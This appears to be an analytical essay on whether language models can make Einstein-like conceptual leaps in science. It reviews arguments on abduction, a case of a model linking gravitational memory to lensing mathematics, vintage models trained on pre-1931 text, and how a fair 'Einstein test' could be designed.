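Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because too few observations required it. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, of which 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, remained unexplained. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. This was reasonable, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by explaining irregularities in Uranus's orbit the same way. A program that only tried to fit the data better would probably have added a planet too.

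Deduction could not have produced Einstein's axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone supplied those axioms, but he considers it impossible for the model to produce them.

That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks language models can do only in part. According to The Decoder, he concedes that they can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But in his view they can't do "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

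His example is Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a sealed elevator in deep space. Something pulls the elevator upwards at a steadily increasing speed. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall together, just as they would under gravity in a vacuum. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating the physical sensation, and that a model would need a similar ability. He proposes connecting AI to world models, programs that simulate an environment in which an agent can act.

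It isn't clear what the sensation adds. Newton's laws already imply that everything in the elevator will seem to fall together, so a model could calculate this without feeling anything. Einstein went further and claimed that no experiment inside the elevator, even one with light, could distinguish acceleration from gravity. A ray of light that crosses an accelerating elevator follows a curved path relative to the walls, so gravity must bend light too. A simulator that follows Newton's laws could display the falling objects but could not confirm Einstein's claim.

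The published record also contained more clues than the argument implies. An object's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. As Zahavy notes, experiments had shown that the two are equal to within about one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they are equal, so a program looking for unexplained coincidences could have found this one. Physicists had also written about the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which acts through fields.

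### Routes without an elevator

Even if Einstein needed the elevator thought experiment, someone else might have reached general relativity without it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes such an objection from Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later reconstruction of the theory. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle with spin 2 carries gravity, and reached the same equations largely by deduction.

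Feynman's derivation shows that the equations don't depend on Einstein's thought experiment, but not that a model could have found them in 1915. The derivation relies on quantum field theory, which did not exist yet and took conceptual jumps of its own to develop. Feynman also knew which equations he was trying to reach.

Balani and Panda offer an example in which the new idea itself came without any imagined sensation. In 1900, Max Planck was trying to explain how much radiation a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics gives every mode of vibration the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no limit to how high the frequencies can go, the total energy comes out infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

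E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. High-frequency modes then need large units, which they rarely receive. If a unit is a tenth of kT, a mode has 95% of its classical energy on average. If the unit is ten times kT, the mode has only 0.05%, and the total is finite.

Balani and Panda say that the infinite prediction drove Planck to this assumption. Historians generally say instead that he found his formula for the spectrum in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements, then introduced the energy units that December to derive it. In the historians' version, he began with good data and a formula that matched them, which suits a language model better than Einstein's situation did. In both versions, he didn't need to imagine any physical sensation, so the example counts against Zahavy's claim that abduction of this kind requires one.

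### Claude and the lensing maps

*Abduction Without a Body* (Farmer, 2026) describes a case in which a language model proposed that two independently developed structures are the same object, an inference Farmer calls identity abduction. To qualify, the proposal must not have been in the prompt, must specify exactly what corresponds to what, and must have a consequence that someone can check afterwards.

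In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 received a figure summarising a model of gravitational memory, the lasting displacement caused by a gravitational wave. It was asked to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ideas that might improve the model. The request didn't mention any other field. Claude remarked that one panel used the same drawing style as maps of weak lensing, the slight stretching of galaxies' images by matter in front of them. Both use short lines without arrowheads, because the quantity they show looks the same after half a turn. Claude then proposed that the memory model's central equations are equivalent to the Kaiser–Squires method, which astronomers use to work out the distribution of matter from the stretching.

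The proposal passed a mathematical check. Any pattern on a sphere is a sum of standard patterns numbered by their degree ℓ, with finer detail at higher degrees. Apart from a constant factor of 2, both sets of equations multiply the pattern of degree ℓ by

(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2)

This gives 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3. It gives zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so neither method can recover those two patterns.

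If this was a genuine abduction, one example is enough to refute the claim that abduction always requires a body. Farmer claims no more than that. A person supplied the strategy of looking for similar pictures, the first checks took place in the same project that produced the idea, and nobody has established that the equivalence was previously unknown. Farmer has designed a benchmark of 30 figures, including decoys that look alike but differ mathematically. He has not yet reported results.

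The case also differs from relativity, because Claude connected two existing pieces of mathematics and did not have to replace either. However, Balani and Panda suggest that Einstein's principle may itself be an identity abduction, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as the same quantity. If so, a language model may already have made the same type of inference as Zahavy's main example of the impossible jump.

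### Does being wrong have to cost something?

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that current models can't make the jump, but they give a different reason. A system will abandon a basic rule, they argue, only if holding on to it becomes more and more costly. They express this as

∂(energy cost) / ∂(error) > 0

which means that the physical cost of a computation has to rise with the size of the error. A language model fails this condition, because a false sentence takes no more electricity to write than a true one.

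In support, they cite tests by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on three Llama models. The questions ranged from recalling known results to applying physics in unfamiliar conditions. The largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17%, but the entropy of its predictions changed by only 0.011 nats (about 0.016 bits), so its uncertainty was almost useless for detecting its mistakes.

That is a weakness, but it doesn't show that errors must consume energy. Balani and Panda also present a theorem that the entropy depends only on the weights, the temperature setting and the context, and conclude that it can't depend on whether the context is familiar. This doesn't follow, because entropy that depends only on those three things can still reflect familiarity, just as a smoke alarm's output depends only on the air that reaches it and can still indicate a fire. Earlier experiments found that networks often become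 less certain on unfamiliar inputs.

Their historical evidence also counts against their argument. They describe how Ludwig Boltzmann suffered professionally for defending the existence of atoms, but Boltzmann was right, and the pressure from physicists who disbelieved him would have pushed him towards the wrong view. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a system built to their specification would form better hypotheses, and they limit the claim to the physical sciences.

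### Is the jump one ability?

Zahavy's argument assumes that the jump is a single ability, which differs between fields only in what the thinker simulates. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, disputes this for mathematics and distinguishes at least four sources of new concepts:

- **Describing a practice:** Turing invented his machine by treating the work of a clerk who follows a rulebook as a mathematical object.
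- **Borrowing from science:** Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy from physics to tell abstract dynamical systems apart.
- **Solving a problem:** Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to explain why a formula with roots solves some equations of the fifth degree and not others.
- **Connecting distant fields:** Here the value lies in linking areas of mathematics that had no obvious relationship.

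According to Gangloff, AI systems do well when the problem already names the kind of object to look for, such as a counterexample or a faster algorithm. Turing had no such candidates to search. He first had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk's routine. Gangloff thinks current models can't take that step because they recombine familiar building blocks, but calls this a conjecture based on what they have produced so far.

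The mathematical results of October and November 2026 came after Gangloff's paper and don't settle the question. The new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture surprised specialists, but codes were already a familiar kind of object. Still, this version of the claim is easier to test than Zahavy's, because mathematicians can check whether a proof introduces a new kind of object.

### A community that invents language

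In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that human intelligence is found in groups and not in individual brains, so he thinks the critics are looking for the missing ability in the wrong place. No single person controls how English changes, and people learn it by living among its speakers. Scientists likewise learn a specialist language from their colleagues and extend it together when they meet something unforeseen.

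Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the rules or the data, as in chess, mathematics and protein folding. But much of science is deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, people said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the regularities from the noise.

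If Collins is right, even a long list of proved theorems would not show that AI can do frontier science, because mathematics is a closed space. Evidence from laboratory-style tasks gives this view some support, since agents often collected results and then failed to use them.

Collins's conclusion about language is less convincing. A model can easily produce a new word or redefine an old one, even with a fixed vocabulary of tokens. It can't get a community to adopt the word on its own, but neither could Einstein. "Spacetime" became part of physics because other physicists found it useful, and they could adopt a machine's term for the same reason. Scientists already discuss their work with language models every day. He may be right that a model needs to take part in a scientific community, but that requirement concerns how people use the model, not what it can compute.

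### The Einstein test

These arguments all predict what would happen if someone trained a model on old physics. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, according to Zhang (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

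A model that derived general relativity would refute Zahavy only if its training text ended before 1907, when Einstein published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. In 1911 he used that idea to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore have read about the jump that Zahavy considers impossible, though it would still have to find the right geometry and equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

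In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, then ask existing models to reconstruct the solutions. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but the discoveries are in the models' training text, so the models may recognise them despite the new wording. A vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date, can't recognise a later discovery if its training text contains nothing written after that date.

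Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a vintage model called Machina Mirabilis on text written before 1900. Zhang reports that Hla wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described relevant observations in the prompts, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The prompts even included Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

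One of the model's answers about the photoelectric effect included the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light consists of separate quanta, but the pulses explain very little without a rule like the one Einstein used for the energy of each quantum, Planck's E = hν. With that rule, his theory predicts that brighter light releases more electrons and higher-frequency light releases faster ones.

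The model did not develop the idea, and its other answers mostly failed. They imitated the language of old physics texts but got the relationships between the phenomena wrong. Readers today also know which phrase to look for, while a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to pick out that sentence.

### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest vintage model its makers knew of in April 2026, which has 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

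Talkie can't take Hassabis's test because its training text ends 15 years after general relativity. It can attempt later inventions, and Levine and colleagues give Turing's 1936 paper and a 1942 patent for photocopying as examples. So far they have tested vintage models on programming in Python, which did not exist in 1930. Each model's prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

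The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though the larger ones did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The most interesting one decoded a shift cipher. The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model turned it into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts and only one character to change, it could also have been luck.

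They also measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times, calculated as the model's total prediction error on each text divided by the text's length. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as expected of a model that has little information about the period. But a description can be surprising because it contains new names and words, so the measure doesn't show how well the model could have predicted the events.

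Some later knowledge still got into the training data. When a user asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the presidency in 1932, and listed several of his laws. Zhang reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Databases can list old texts under the wrong date, and libraries can introduce errors when they digitise them. Such leaks are a serious problem for the Einstein test, because a single misdated article on relativity could make a failure look like a success.

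### Why these failures settle little

Talkie's poor results are weak evidence for the critics, even though a leak cannot explain them, because a small model can fail for many reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses almost four times as many weights per token as talkie has in total, and its training text was about 127 times as long, so its pretraining alone took nearly 500 times as much computation. Levine and colleagues described a model at the level of GPT-3 as their next step, so talkie is weaker than the leading model of 2020. GPT-3's failures in mathematics gave no sign that models of the same general type would be settling famous conjectures six years later.

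The training text differs in quality as well as length. Talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests, and removing questions that made no sense for 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest. Talkie's text is also mainly English, while much of the work Einstein relied on was in other languages. Bernhard Riemann wrote about curved spaces in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published in French the mathematics that Einstein later used.

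Some evidence suggests that more data would not be enough. Zhang describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model of orbital motion on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but instead of finding Newton's law, it came up with a different wrong law for each system. Data can't have been scarce, so the result shows that a network can learn from examples without finding the simple rule behind them.

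But a language model, unlike a model of orbits, can write down a hypothesis, look for a counterexample and try again. GPT-5.5 found many more unfamiliar physical laws when the EvoSCM system made it work this way than when it worked as an ordinary agent.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers could attribute a failure to the architecture only if they held everything else equal. They could train a language model and a system with a simulated world on the same historical texts, with the same amount of computation, and compare the results, but nobody has done this. If Zahavy is right, only the system with the simulated world would reach the new axioms.

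A vintage model would also have to be capable enough for its failure to be informative. Its modern twin should be able to do advanced physics, and the vintage model itself should be able to derive known results from its own period. Today's strongest models get part of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so a vintage model would need a large set of such problems that reveal no modern knowledge.

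Researchers could then use hints to find where a model gets stuck. They could first ask only for a better theory of gravity, then point out that the two kinds of mass are equal, then describe the elevator, and finally state Einstein's assumptions. Zahavy would be right about the sticking point if the model succeeded only at the last stage, and wrong if it succeeded with no hints. The override test by Shi and colleagues resembles the later stages, because its questions stated the constraints that excluded the default answer.

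The grading would have to guard against hindsight. A model that writes 10,000 theories may produce a good one by chance, so it should choose which theory to put forward. Judges should then evaluate that theory alongside other proposals, without knowing which came from the model. The test should also cover many discoveries from several sciences, to show whether a success came from chance or from information about the discovery leaking into the training data.

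The hardest part is the comparison with people, since no living physicist can forget relativity and we have only history as a rough substitute. Einstein needed eight years to get from the equivalence of acceleration and gravity to the final equations, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In 1913 they came close to the right equations but rejected them by mistake. A model that gets a single prompt and a few pages to answer faces a much harder task, so it should be able to work for a long time, keep notes and return to ideas it has dropped.

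Other experts with the same literature did not find general relativity. Max Abraham, Gustav Mie and Gunnar Nordström all published rival theories of gravity between 1912 and 1914. Nordström's was consistent with special relativity, but it implied that gravity doesn't bend light, which turned out to be wrong. A model that proposed Nordström's theory would fail the Einstein test, even though it would have matched one of the best physicists of the time.

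Researchers could also compare people and models in a simulated world whose laws are new to both. Familiar concepts would have to fail in that world, or working out its laws would not require new concepts.
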